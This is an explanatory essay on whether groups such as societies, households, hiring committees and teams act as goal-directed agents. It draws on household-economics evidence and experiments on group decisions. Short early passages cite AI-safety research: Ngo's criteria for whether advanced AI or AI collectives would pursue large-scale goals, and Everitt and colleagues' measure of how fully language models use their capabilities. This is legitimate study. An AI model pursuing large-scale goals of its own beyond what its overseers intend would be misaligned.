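At least one philosopher argued in 2023 that an entire society can be an agent, even without the formal structure of a state or company. For example, when a country's people slow the spread of an epidemic, some may stay at home because they are afraid and others to protect their neighbours. A trader who cares only about profit may also help by selling protective equipment at a high price. The society seems to be pursuing a goal that some contributors don't have.

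Critics may say that a society's goal is redundant because everything about the society depends on its members, that a society doesn't control its own behaviour, or that it merely behaves as if it had a goal. The functionalist defence against all three is that whatever plays the role of a goal in a society is a goal. Likewise, explaining events by a person's goals is not redundant just because the person consists of cells.

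This answers the charge of redundancy, but it doesn't show that anything in a particular society plays the role of a goal. Suppose masks run out. If the government responds by closing theatres and paying people to stay at home, the state is pursuing the same goal by other means. If each person separately finds another way to avoid infection, their individual aims explain the change. The case for counting the society as an agent, in addition to the state and the individuals, would be stronger if people corrected one another when the common effort slackened, and newcomers adopted this practice. Some societies may do this to a limited extent, for a few goals. Dennett's approach can allow for that, but hearing that a system has some agency is less informative if many other systems have at least a little too.

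### Six ways of being more or less goal-directed

It may be more informative to ask in which respects a group is an agent. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, proposes six criteria for judging whether advanced AI systems would pursue large-scale goals:

- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning: it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones.
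- Consequentialism: it chooses among plans by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: its choices are sensitive to effects that are far away or far in the future.
- Coherence: it is internally unified in carrying out the single plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: it adapts its plans when circumstances change.

Ngo thinks the intentional stance works only when we already have some idea of a system's goals, which we may not have for an unfamiliar AI. This is less of a problem with couples and committees, because we know a lot about what people tend to want.

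Each criterion is a matter of degree, and Ngo doesn't claim that the list is complete. The table below applies the criteria to three of the groups from the opening section. The entries are rough judgments about typical cases.

| | Two parents | Hiring committee | Bakery chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Consider how their quarrels affect the children | Considers who its advertisement might put off | Forecasts how a new shop will affect its old ones |
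| Planning | Compare a few options, but often follow habit | Compares a few ways to fill one post | Employs people to compare plans for years ahead |
| Consequentialism | Weigh outcomes, but also keep inconvenient promises | Weighs outcomes within rules of fairness | Weighs mainly profit, within the law |
| Scale | Look decades ahead, but for a few people | Looks at one department's needs | Works in several cities, but may focus on the next quarter |
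| Coherence | High when they agree, but they can't outvote each other | High if all three keep to the votes | Uneven, because departments want different things |
| Flexibility | Can change plans over breakfast | Can readvertise, but can't choose a different task | Can change almost anything, but slowly |

The company does best on planning and perhaps on scale, but the small groups may do better on coherence and flexibility. Adding up the six ratings would hide these differences. A group with a low rating can still be an agent. The kitchen robot is an agent even though it has no long plans and doesn't need to represent itself.

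At the end of the same discussion, Ngo applies the criteria to collectives of AI systems. He sees no reason why the six traits must belong to a single neural network, and says it is most natural to think of coherence in connection with a collective. Members that have learned to cooperate are more likely to form a goal-directed whole, even if none of them is very goal-directed alone, while competition among them can make the whole less goal-directed. If members specialise, the collective might be much more of an agent than any of them. A company can resemble such a collective when no one in it could both run the ovens and negotiate the leases.

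He also urges caution about whole societies, because the fact that a society achieved something large and lasting is poor evidence that it set out to do so. Humanity came to dominate the world over thousands of years because many individuals, with no common plan, tried to extend their own influence in the short term.

### Measuring how fully a group uses its abilities

A group might do badly because it isn't really trying or because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, propose a way to separate the two. They compare what a system achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its relevant capabilities:

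GD = (*A* − *B*) / (*C* − *B*)

Here *A* is the system's average result on a task, *B* is the average result of choosing actions at random, and *C* is the best average result that its capabilities allow. A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its capabilities. A score of 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse. A score above 1 means someone has underestimated its capabilities.

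Everitt and colleagues used this to study language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using imprecise measurements that it could repeat. To estimate *C*, they first tested how accurately the model could measure a single block, then simulated how well it would choose blocks if it made errors of that size. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. One wrote that it should probably measure again, but did not. Most of the models, which dated from early 2025 or before, fell short of a full score, and encouraging one of them to try harder helped only somewhat.

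The same formula can apply to a human team. Suppose two teams of three take a 60-question quiz, with 20 questions each on history, science and sport. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing would get 15 right on average. The numbers below are invented. To find *C*, the organisers tested each team's best member in each subject separately on similar questions and added up the results.

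| | Experts | Beginners |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing (*B*) | 15 | 15 |
| Possible with their abilities (*C*) | 54 | 27 |
| Actual result (*A*) | 28 | 26 |
| GD | 13/39 ≈ 0.33 | 11/12 ≈ 0.92 |

The experts win by two points but score much lower for goal-directedness. Perhaps they chatted through half the questions, while the beginners passed each one to the person most likely to know the answer.

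For a group, though, it's not obvious what counts as a capability. Suppose the experts failed because the historian was too shy to contradict the others. If the team's capabilities include everything its members know, its score is 0.33. But if shyness counts as a limit on what the team can do, *C* might be only 30, and the score for the same evening would rise to 13/15, or about 0.87. Everitt and colleagues face a similar difficulty. Their method assumes that a model understands how the smaller tasks fit together, because otherwise a poor result might reflect poor planning. The difficulty matters in practice because psychologists have found in experiments that teams often fail to use information their members have.

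### Whether any behaviour fits some goal

The formula also measures only how well a system pursues the goal someone has chosen for the test. The experts might have come to the quiz mainly to enjoy themselves, and pursued that goal perfectly. More generally, Ngo points out that we can describe practically any behaviour as maximising something, so every group may seem fully goal-directed if we choose the right goal.

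Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) develop this worry in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* with the example of a mouse in a maze. On an earlier definition by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, the mouse has cheese as its goal to the extent that we can predict its movements by assuming it is trying to reach the cheese by the best route. But if there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, and a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one that is searching. Even when there is cheese, the mouse might want this particular piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry.

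Looking inside a system may not settle how goal-directed it is. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to a thousand small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to identify a network's task from its internal settings, but these programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness measures how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. They don't think such measures are useless, but they want researchers to state their assumptions and study behaviour in realistic simulations.

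The case of the missing cheese is easier to answer. If nothing the mouse does makes any difference, the best possible result equals the random one. In Everitt and colleagues' formula, *C* − *B* is then zero, so the mouse has no score and can't be called fully goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this method could in theory deal with such cases. The method would also exclude a committee's supposed goal of making the sun rise.

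If we decide afterwards that the experts wanted to get exactly 28 questions right, that doesn't help us predict how they will do next week. A proposed goal should let us make new predictions about what the group will do when circumstances change. Suppose the department set up the hiring committee to find the best teacher, but we suspect the committee is really trying to finish by Friday. Both goals might explain everything it has done so far. On Thursday an outstanding teacher asks for a few more days to apply. If the committee waits for her, it probably isn't just trying to finish by Friday. If it refuses even though it has no good candidate, our suspicion looks more plausible.

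No number of such tests could rule out every more specific goal. The committee may want the best teacher, or the best teacher who is also good company, and its choices might never reveal which. The same is true of individual people, and we can usually predict what they will do without knowing exactly which goal they have. So Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a judgment about goal-directedness depends on how we describe the goal, but once we have chosen a description, the group's behaviour can still prove us wrong. The judgment can also differ from one goal to another. Two parents might reliably do what is best for their children's education for twenty years but abandon their plan to save money every summer.

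## Whether households choose as a single agent

Economists have traditionally assumed that a household chooses like a single agent, with one set of preferences and one budget. This assumption is called the unitary model. Two parents who always find money for school but never for savings may value education more, as one person might. Or they may never have agreed on what the family values, so each decision goes to whoever has more influence that month. Economists try to tell these cases apart by studying what households buy and how they divide their work.

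### Why it shouldn't matter who gets the money

Suppose a mother and father have £100 a week left after rent and bills, and spend it on children's clothes and fishing tackle. In the unitary model, a single utility function ranks every combination of the two, giving a higher number to combinations the household prefers. If *c* and *f* are the amounts spent on clothes and fishing, the household maximises

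*U*(*c*, *f*), subject to *c* + *f* = *m* + *d*

where *m* is the mother's part of the money and *d* is the father's.

Now suppose the government takes £10 a week from the father and gives it to the mother. The sum *m* + *d* is still £100, so the household can afford the same combinations as before. It also ranks them the same way, because *U* doesn't depend on whose money it is. The household should therefore buy the same combination again. Economists call this prediction income pooling.

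A household could come to choose like this because its members reach a consensus, as Paul Samuelson described, or because one dominant member's preferences prevail, as Gary Becker described. A household of Becker's kind would pass the test, but its choices might reflect only that one person's goals.

### Bargaining without waste

The collective model, which the economist Pierre-André Chiappori proposed in 1988, gives each partner separate preferences and assumes only that their choices are efficient. A choice is efficient if no alternative would make one partner better off without making the other worse off. Suppose the mother, deciding alone, would spend £80 of the £100 on clothes, and the father £40. Any amount from £40 to £80 is efficient, because any change that helped one would hurt the other. Spending £30 would be inefficient, since both would rather spend £40.

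An efficient household acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities,

μ*M* + (1 − μ)*D*

where *M* and *D* are the mother's and father's utility functions and μ, a number between 0 and 1, measures her influence. If *M* = 0.8 ln *c* + 0.2 ln *f* and *D* = 0.4 ln *c* + 0.6 ln *f*, the household spends 40 + 40μ pounds on clothes. With equal influence (μ = 0.5), that comes to £60. If the extra £10 in her purse raises μ to 0.6, it comes to £64, although the family is no richer.

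Money might change a mother's influence because each partner compares any proposal with what would happen if cooperation broke down. Shelly Lundberg and Robert Pollak suggested that partners may then stay married without cooperating, rather than divorce. A mother with money of her own has less to lose from a breakdown, so she can hold out for more.

Couples who don't cooperate at all can end up much worse off than if they had cooperated. The lecture slides *Macro Het Agents 081* (Ríos-Rull 2023) describe partners who each decide how many hours to work and share whatever their wages buy. An extra hour of work benefits both partners, but only the one who works it loses an hour of leisure. If each ignores the other's benefit, both work too little. Ríos-Rull writes of treating households as agents that "Agent is a way for the theory to ignore the issue".

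If μ stayed the same whoever held the money, the weighted sum would itself be a fixed utility function, and a couple who disagreed about almost everything could still pass the unitary test. The test therefore detects whether the balance between the partners depends on who holds the money, which is a narrower question than whether they want the same things.

### When Britain began paying mothers

Comparing families where the mother earns more with families where the father does is a poor test of pooling, because the couples may also have different tastes. A British reform phased in over three years from 1977 came closer to an experiment. It merged a taxable cash allowance and an income tax deduction for children into one tax-free payment, according to the US Social Security Administration's *Children's Allowances in the United Kingdom*. The deduction had typically raised the father's take-home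 pay, while the new child benefit went to the mother.

Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, looked for the effects in a national survey of family spending. They studied clothing, where it is fairly clear who benefits from a purchase. As the money moved to mothers, spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to spending on men's. If families had pooled their income, moving the money should have made no difference.

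But women's clothing might have taken a larger share in those years for some other reason. Hotchkiss (2005), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, a follow-up with the same main title, found a similar rise among childless couples, whom the reform didn't affect. Ward-Batts (2008), in *Out of the Wallet and into the Purse*, then examined many more goods, using data on individual households. Parents spent a larger share of their income on toys and pocket money and a smaller share on cigars, pipe tobacco and snuff, while childless couples showed no similar shifts. A change in women's fashions could explain the clothing figures, but it is unlikely to explain why only parents spent a smaller share on men's tobacco. The case against pooling in 1970s Britain therefore rests more on Ward-Batts's results than on the original ones.

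A second British reform, in April 2003, allowed a test under more modern conditions. Low-paid families had been receiving a tax credit, usually with the main earner's wages. The credit averaged about £81 a week, compared with an average income of about £201 for the main earner in couples receiving it. The government then split the credit and paid the part for children to whichever partner mainly looked after them, but kept the amounts much the same. Fisher (2014), in *British Tax Credit Simplification, the Intra-household Distribution of Income and Family Consumption*, compared low-income couples before and after the reform, using middle-income couples to estimate what would have happened without it.

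Fisher found no effect on broad categories of spending, but some changes within them. Couples spent more on toys, games and musical instruments, and less on gambling. Some of the strongest effects were on things the whole family uses, as couples spent more on the home and less on holidays. Partners who both put the family first may still disagree about whether it needs a new sofa or a holiday. The effects were modest, and a few may be due to chance because the study looked at many kinds of spending, but they are hard to reconcile with pooling.

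Pooling may still hold in some places. Fisher mentions a 2012 study by Braido, Olinto and Perrone that found no evidence of gender bias in how Brazilian households divided their resources. He also discusses a model by Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt in which pooling can emerge as men and women become more equal, so it no longer matters which partner gets a benefit.

Yet even partners who decide separately can pass the test. Suppose each parent independently chooses to spend £30 a week on the children. If £10 of weekly income moves from the father to the mother, she can spend £40 on them and he can spend £20. The children still get £60, and each parent has as much left for other things as before, so neither has a reason to change their spending again. The household has therefore pooled its income, even though the parents never agreed on what to buy.

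### Couples compared with single people

Pooling might fail simply because people in general don't choose as consistently as economic theory assumes. *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations* (Browning and Chiappori, 1998) addressed this by comparing couples with people living alone in Canadian spending surveys. The test relies on a surprising property of consistent choice.

Suppose a penny rise in the price of coffee leads someone to buy two more grams of bread, once we give her just enough extra money to be as well off as before. With the same kind of compensation, a penny rise in the price of bread should then lead her to buy two more grams of coffee. Let *e* be the least she can spend to reach a given level of satisfaction. A tiny rise in the price of bread raises *e* by that rise times the amount of bread she buys, so her demand for bread is the derivative of *e* with respect to the bread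 price. The effect of the coffee price on her demand for bread is therefore a second derivative of *e*, taken with respect to the bread price and then the coffee price. The effect of the bread price on her demand for coffee is the same derivative taken in the opposite order, which gives the same result.

A couple can violate this symmetry because prices may also change the balance between the partners. If a rise in the price of coffee strengthens the mother's position and she wants more bread than the father does, the household will buy more bread for that reason too. In the collective model, the full effect of the price of good *j* on purchases of good *i* is

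*s*ᵢⱼ = σᵢⱼ + *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼ

Here σᵢⱼ is the symmetric effect when the balance is held fixed, *v*ⱼ is the effect of the price of *j* on the balance, and *u*ᵢ is the effect of the balance on purchases of *i*. Prices can break the symmetry only through this one balance, so the model still restricts what an efficient couple can do.

Browning and Chiappori found that single people's spending was consistent with symmetry. Couples' spending was not, but it was consistent with the weaker condition for efficiency. This is some evidence that symmetry fails for couples because there are two people in the household. The result doesn't prove that couples are efficient, since a test may miss waste that is small or takes an unusual form.

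An efficient couple is quite close to a single agent. At any given moment it chooses as a single agent would if its preferences were a weighted combination of the partners', and an observer notices a difference only when those weights change. Similarly, a state may spend less on the army and more on schools after an election brings a new party to power, and nobody concludes that it has stopped being an agent. But an election is an accepted way of changing a state's priorities, whereas a couple's may change because a cheque is made out to one partner instead of the other, without either having suggested the change.

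### Men's and women's plots in Burkina Faso

The collective model assumes that couples waste nothing. Farming households in Burkina Faso, in West Africa, offer an unusually direct test of this assumption because husbands and wives often grow the same crop on separate plots. *Gender, Agricultural Production and the Theory of the Household* (Udry 1995, final version published 1996) compared their harvests.

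The test assumes that each additional hour of work on a plot adds less to the harvest than the hour before. Suppose a couple has two identical plots, one controlled by him and one by her, and the harvest from each, in sacks, equals the square root of the hours worked there. With 400 hours on his plot and 100 on hers, the household gets 20 + 10 = 30 sacks. With 250 hours on each, it gets about 31.6. Whatever the couple want to do with the harvest, they could divide the extra grain so that both were better off. An efficient household should therefore work similar plots equally hard, no matter who controls them or how much influence each partner has.

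Udry had usable data on 4,655 plots from 150 households in six villages. Survey workers had visited the households about every ten days for three growing seasons. He compared plots planted with the same crop by the same household in the same year, adjusting for size, soil and location. Women's plots yielded less than men's, by about 30 percent of the average yield. Even for vegetables, in which women tended to specialise, the gap was 26 percent. Men and children put less work into the women's plots, and households put nearly all their manure on the men's, although spreading it more evenly would have increased the harvest.

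Udry found no sign in the recorded soil types and slopes that women had poorer land, though the survey may have missed other differences in quality. The gap remained on plots within 100 metres of home, so long walks to distant fields did not explain it. He also found no significant difference in how much men's and women's plots produced with the same labour and manure.

Udry estimated that the households could have grown about 6 percent more of these crops by spreading their labour and manure better between men's and women's plots. Spreading them better across all the households in a village could have raised output by about 13 percent. So families coordinated their farming imperfectly, but better than neighbours did. A single agent that consistently wanted more grain would not put all its manure on half of its fields, so the household was not acting as a single agent in this respect.

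This may be partly because husbands and wives each care more about the output of their own plots. A wife could give her land to her husband in return for an income. But the land she receives at marriage also secures her share of the household's wealth, and Udry points out that these villages had no financial asset that could safely replace it. People who trust each other's promises might come closer to efficiency. Kazianga and Wahhaj (2015) also rejected efficiency in Burkina Faso, but in nuclear families the yields on individual plots were close to those on the family's shared fields. *Gender Gap in Agricultural Productivity and Differences in Crop Choice* (Nikiema and Bitibale, 2024) still describes the sources of the gender gap in farming as unresolved.

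A household that wastes resources in this way may still be an agent. Companies lose money when departments hoard staff or equipment, and we still count them as agents. Efficiency doesn't require an agent either. If the villagers had been able to hire workers and rent land freely, competition might have evened out yields across the village without the village having any goal.

### Paying off a house while disagreeing about money

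In the unitary model, a single preference ranking explains everything a household buys. A household can be a goal-directed agent with much less agreement than that. Suppose a couple wants to own their house in twenty years, but buys more toys and less tobacco when more of the income goes to the mother. They would fail the pooling test. If the father then loses his job, they might still cancel their holiday and take in a lodger to keep up the mortgage payments. They would be pursuing the same goal by different means, even though they never agreed on how much to spend on tobacco.

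Raising a child can be a joint goal in the same way. Both parents may want their daughter to do well at school, while the mother thinks she needs a piano and the father thinks she needs more time outdoors. If paying the benefit to the mother leads the family to buy the piano, this shows that the parents disagree about how to pursue the goal, and perhaps about its exact content, but it gives us no reason to think they have stopped pursuing it together.

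These examples don't show that the couple is a group agent, since Bratman could explain both with the partners' linked intentions. The evidence would be stronger if the father came to prefer a car to the house but kept paying toward the house because the couple had decided on it together. Surveys of household spending record the payment but not his reason for making it.

### Members who never agreed to join

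The examples so far have been households of two adults, and a baby is harder to fit in. Gilbert's joint commitment requires people to express their readiness to be committed, and Pettit's account requires members to play their parts knowingly. A newborn can do neither, although most people would say that she belongs to the family from birth.

Children come to take part in a household's activities and decisions gradually, so any age chosen as the point when a child becomes part of the agent would be arbitrary. A two-year-old helps to put toys away, a seven-year-old objects to moving house, and a fifteen-year-old may persuade her parents to stay. In a baby's first months, it seems reasonable to say that only the parents form the agent and that they look after the baby as a hospital looks after its patients.

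At least one philosopher has argued that even infants can take part, because they cooperate with and respond to their caregivers. On this view, joint commitment and voluntary membership both come in degrees. This is partly right, since a baby who opens her mouth for the spoon is contributing to the meal. But she isn't helping to pay off the house, and it would be a stretch to say that she is committed to doing so.

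A person can belong to a group without helping to direct it. Most citizens are born into their state and never agreed to join, and the flour driver can work for the bakery chain without knowing its aims. A group agent needs enough people to keep it directed at its goals, but not every member has to help. In a family with a baby, the adults can do this, and the child can gain influence as she grows. Infants are therefore a problem for theories that make agreement a condition of membership, but not for the definition of a goal-directed agent.

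Researchers who study households also have to decide who belongs to one. In the survey that Udry used, a household's members worked together on at least one common field under a single decision-maker and drew much of their staple food from granaries that person controlled. Some people, such as babies, ate from the granaries but couldn't work in the fields. When membership was unclear, the survey workers let the head of the household decide.

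## Whether committees and teams reason and act as one

Laboratory experiments can compare individuals and groups making the same decision, or the same people deciding first separately and then together. A survey of household spending doesn't allow this comparison because it can't show what each partner would have bought alone. Most groups in the experiments have two to six members.

The experiments test several properties that are easy to confuse. A hiring committee is competent if it tends to appoint people who do the job well. It is consistent if its choices fit together, so that it doesn't switch from preferring Smith to preferring Jones without learning anything new. It has the goal of making a good appointment if something about the group keeps it trying to make one. A committee that always appoints the tallest applicant for a teaching job is consistent, but it is probably bad at finding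 good teachers and may not be trying to find them.

### Dividing £100

Groups are more likely than individuals to make the choices that standard game theory predicts, according to *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012). Those predictions assume that players reason without mistakes and care only about their own winnings. *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012), a review of 25 years of research, reached much the same conclusion.

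In the ultimatum game, for example, a proposer suggests how to divide £100 with a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide it that way, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Individual proposers offer about £40 on average, and responders often refuse offers below £30. If both players cared only about money, the responder would accept even £1, because the alternative is nothing, and the proposer, expecting this, would offer £1 and keep £99.

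Gary Bornstein and Ilan Yaniv compared individuals with groups of three in 1998. Charness and Sutter (see *Suggested further reading*) report that the groups demanded about 10 percentage points more for themselves, so if an individual would keep £60 of £100, a group might keep £70. Groups also seemed to accept smaller offers, but there were too few cases to be sure.

This result is weak evidence about consistency, since a generous player can be just as consistent as a selfish one. It might show that groups pursue money more single-mindedly, but the behavior of individual members can explain that without assuming the group has a greed of its own. Christopher Robert and Peter Carnevale found that the offer of a group's most competitive member best predicted the group's offer. When members played again alone, their offers stayed low, so the discussion had apparently changed what they wanted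 or what they thought they could get away with.

Groups also cooperate less than individuals in the prisoner's dilemma. Each side in this game earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so game theory predicts that both will defect, even though both would earn more if they cooperated. In one experiment that Kugler and colleagues describe, a single member who wanted to defect led the whole group to defect in over half of the cases. Groups may defect more because members encourage one another's selfishness, expect the worst of the other group, or feel less exposed when outsiders can't tell who suggested what.

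Pairs may differ from larger committees in the dictator game, where one side decides how much of its money to give the other. Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui found no significant difference between pairs and individuals, and when the two members of a pair had given different amounts alone, the more generous one had more influence on the joint decision. Wolfgang Luhan and colleagues later found that groups of three gave almost 40 percent less than individuals. But Luhan's groups typed to each other on computers, while Cason and Mui's pairs talked face to face and collected their money in front of the room, so it's not clear whether the extra person or the anonymity made the difference.

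A guessing game makes it easier to tell reasoning from selfishness. Every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and a fixed prize goes to whoever is closest to two thirds of the average. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If everyone works that out, the best guess is 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to zero. Groups and individuals make similar guesses in the first round, but groups' guesses fall towards zero faster, and groups tend to win more when they play against individuals. Larger groups learn faster than smaller ones. This is evidence of competence, since the groups are better at working out what the others will do.

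### When a vote makes consistent people inconsistent

To test consistency, researchers often use pairs of gambles like these:

- Choice 1: £3,000 for certain, or an 80 percent chance of £4,000.
- Choice 2: a 25 percent chance of £3,000, or a 20 percent chance of £4,000.

Many people take the certain £3,000 in the first choice and the 20 percent chance of £4,000 in the second. This violates expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Suppose someone draws a card and offers you the first choice only if it is a heart, which happens a quarter of the time. If you plan to take the £3,000, you have a 25 percent chance of getting it, and if you plan to gamble, you have a 20 percent chance of £4,000. These are the options in the second choice. According to the theory, the card draw shouldn't change which option you prefer.

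John Bone, John Hey and John Suckling tested pairs of people for this inconsistency in *Are Groups More (or Less) Consistent Than Individuals* (1999). The pairs' agreed choices were about as inconsistent as individuals' choices, and taking part in a pair hardly made people more consistent afterwards.

Two people who disagree have no majority, so they must reach an agreement. Three people can vote, which adds a new source of inconsistency. Suppose Ada, Ben and Chloe have to invest some money together and face the two choices above.

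| | Choice 1 | Choice 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | £3,000 for certain | 25% chance of £3,000 |
| Ben | 80% chance of £4,000 | 20% chance of £4,000 |
| Chloe | £3,000 for certain | 20% chance of £4,000 |
| Majority | £3,000 for certain | 20% chance of £4,000 |

Ada is cautious both times and Ben takes the larger prize both times, so each is consistent. Chloe is inconsistent, and because she is in the majority on both votes, the group makes the same choices she does. Unlike the committee that contradicted itself about research and teaching, this group can be inconsistent only if at least one member is.

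Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*, tested whether this matters in practice. People made choices alone, then in groups of three that decided either by majority or unanimously, then alone again. By combining the first set of individual choices on paper, the researchers separated the effect of the voting rule from that of discussion. In a task like the one above, discussion made almost no difference, but the voting rule made groups depart from expected utility theory more often than individuals did.

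Groups did better on choices where one option is clearly better once someone sees why. For example, suppose one lottery ticket gives a 10 percent chance of £50 and another gives a 6 percent chance of £50 plus a 5 percent chance of £60. The second is better because it gives an 11 percent chance of at least £50 and sometimes pays £60. Someone who looks only at the chance of winning exactly £50 might choose the first. Baillon and colleagues' groups made such mistakes less often than individuals, partly because of the voting and partly because one member sometimes convinced the other two during discussion. Charness, Karni and Levin had earlier found that larger groups make these mistakes less often. They also found that people usually made fewer when the task was clearer, which suggests that these are mistakes rather than unusual tastes.

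Small groups are therefore not generally more or less consistent than their members. They catch errors that one member can point out to the others, but no member can offer a proof when the inconsistency comes from attitudes to risk. *Collective Rationality*, an experiment registered for late 2025, was designed to test groups of three and five more directly. Participants make many choices under different budgets, first alone and then together, and an index measures how far these choices are from fitting a single ranking of the options.

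If inconsistency of this kind ruled out agency, most individual people would not be agents either. But being as consistent as an individual isn't evidence that a group is an agent, since one partner's preferences may always prevail, as in Becker's model of the household.

### Decoys, lost causes and changed conditions

Groups sometimes choose less consistently than individuals. Suppose a hiring committee is choosing between Smith, a better researcher, and Jones, a better teacher. A third person who resembles Smith but is slightly worse in every way then applies. Nobody would appoint the third applicant, but the comparison may make Smith look better and tip the committee in her favour. This is inconsistent, because a committee's preference between two people shouldn't depend on a third whom it would never choose. In an experiment with imaginary job applicants, Jerel Slaughter and colleagues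 found that such a decoy influenced groups more than individuals.

Glen Whyte found that groups were also more likely than individuals to put more money into a failing project because they had already spent so much on it. Persisting with a plan is different from persisting with a goal, though both can look like determination. A group that wants a profit should abandon a project that can no longer make one. A committee that has publicly committed to one plan may lack this situational robustness.

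The evidence that groups bid worse than individuals in auctions is weaker than it first appears. When several people bid for something of the same unknown value, such as a jar of coins, the winner is often whoever overestimated it most. Kugler and colleagues conclude from a study by James Cox and Stephen Hayne that groups are more prone to overbidding of this kind. Charness and Sutter report that the same study found no significant overall difference in overbidding, and that winning groups overbid significantly more in only one of four versions. In a separate experiment on company takeovers, groups bid better than individuals.

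A group may also be slow to notice that the world has changed. In *Decisions from Experience*, where people learned from repeated outcomes which option was better, groups lost their advantage over individuals once conditions changed. They behaved as if they had a better memory, but what they remembered was out of date. In a different game, however, David Cooper and John Kagel found that groups could apply what they had learned when the numbers changed, while individuals could not, because the groups had worked out why a strategy succeeded. A climbing team might likewise keep taking the route that worked last year, or it might understand that the route worked because the snow was frozen and avoid it on a warm day.

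In the most extensive recent comparison, *The Task Space*, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 1,231 people 20 tasks at three levels of difficulty and had them work alone, in threes or in sixes. Depending on the task, groups did anything from three times worse to 60 percent better than the best individual working alone. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Do Teams Outperform Individuals* explains that teams did well at making words from a set of letters, where everyone can see that a word is right, but badly at writing and choosing an advertising slogan, where they had no such check and were more likely to argue.

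These results help explain why earlier studies disagreed, since most used only one or a few tasks. They concern only competence, and a team that writes a poor slogan may have tried as hard as a team that writes a good one.

A group's decision rule also affects how rationally it chooses. Curşeu, Jansen and Chappin (2013), in *Decision Rules and Group Rationality*, compared 91 groups that worked collaboratively with 85 that used a consultative rule, which normally means that one person decides after hearing the others. The collaborative groups chose more rationally, even after accounting for their members' average rationality. But groups in general still didn't choose more rationally than their most rational member, so the experiments don't show that a group's reasoning usually goes beyond what someone in it could do alone.

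### The evidence that only one member has

Talking can help a group only if its members mention what they know. Suppose Ada, Ben and Chloe are choosing between Smith, who has six strengths, and Jones, who has four. Each of them knows all four of Jones's strengths but only two of Smith's, a different two each. To each of them, Jones looks better, by four strengths to two. If they shared everything they knew, Smith would look better, by six to four. Psychologists call this a hidden profile because no member can see who is better until the group pools its information.

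Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the method in 1985. They asked groups of four students to choose one of three imaginary candidates for student president, and wrote the descriptions so that one candidate was clearly the best. When every student read all the information, 67 percent preferred this candidate before the discussion, and 83 percent of the groups then chose him. In other groups, each student got only part of the information, though the four together had all of it. About a quarter of these students preferred the best candidate at first. They could have identified him by sharing their information, but only 18 percent of these groups chose him.

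Part of the explanation is probability. Suppose each of four members has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to all four then has a probability of 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent, of coming up, compared with 30 percent for a fact known to only one. People also make the problem worse. Kugler and colleagues note that groups treat shared information as more important and think better of members who mention it. If Chloe mentions a strength of Smith's that nobody else has heard of, her colleagues can't confirm it, and she may not mention it again.

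Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies, with 3,189 groups, in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. They also mentioned far more of the shared facts than of the facts known to only one person. Groups that brought up more of these unshared facts tended to decide better. The pattern is well established, but researchers in these studies arrange the information so that first impressions mislead everyone. In ordinary committees, the evidence that members share will often support the right choice.

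Hidden profiles matter mainly for judging a group's competence, but they also raise a question about what the group believes. If only Ada knows that Smith once rescued a failing course, then for judging the committee's agency, the committee probably doesn't know it, because the fact can't guide what the committee does until Ada mentions it. Similarly, the measure of how fully the quiz team used its abilities depended on whether the shy historian's knowledge counted as the team's.

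As with Ada's lie about the applicant's research, someone who asked each student for a first preference would usually have predicted the choice better than an observer who treated the students as a group trying to find the best candidate. But here that could have happened even if nobody lied and every student wanted the best candidate. The observer mistakenly assumed that the group had as much information as she did, when she should have considered what the members were likely to tell one another.

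### Whether some teams are good at everything

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists explain by a general intelligence factor. Anita Woolley and colleagues proposed in 2010 that groups have a similar factor. They studied 699 people in groups of two to five, who worked on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and planning a shopping trip. One factor accounted for 43 percent of the variation in scores among the 40 groups of three in their first study, and 44 percent among the 152 groups in their second.

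The factor also predicted how well the groups in the first study later played draughts against a computer (a correlation of 0.52), and did so much better than the members' average intelligence. With only 40 groups, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.7. Across both studies, groups scored higher when their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of 0.26), and lower when a few people did most of the talking (−0.41).

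In 2017, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from this work and later studies, and found that the general factor explained little of the variation in performance on most individual tasks. They also argued that a few groups making hardly any effort could produce the appearance of a general ability, because such groups would do badly at everything. In the same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies with 312 people in which members' intelligence accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups.

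The largest analysis so far supports Woolley. In 2021, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and it predicted performance on tasks they hadn't used to measure it. How members worked together mattered more than their individual skill. The sample is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. But a single factor can appear for several reasons, including differences in effort, so a larger sample doesn't fully answer Credé and Howardson.

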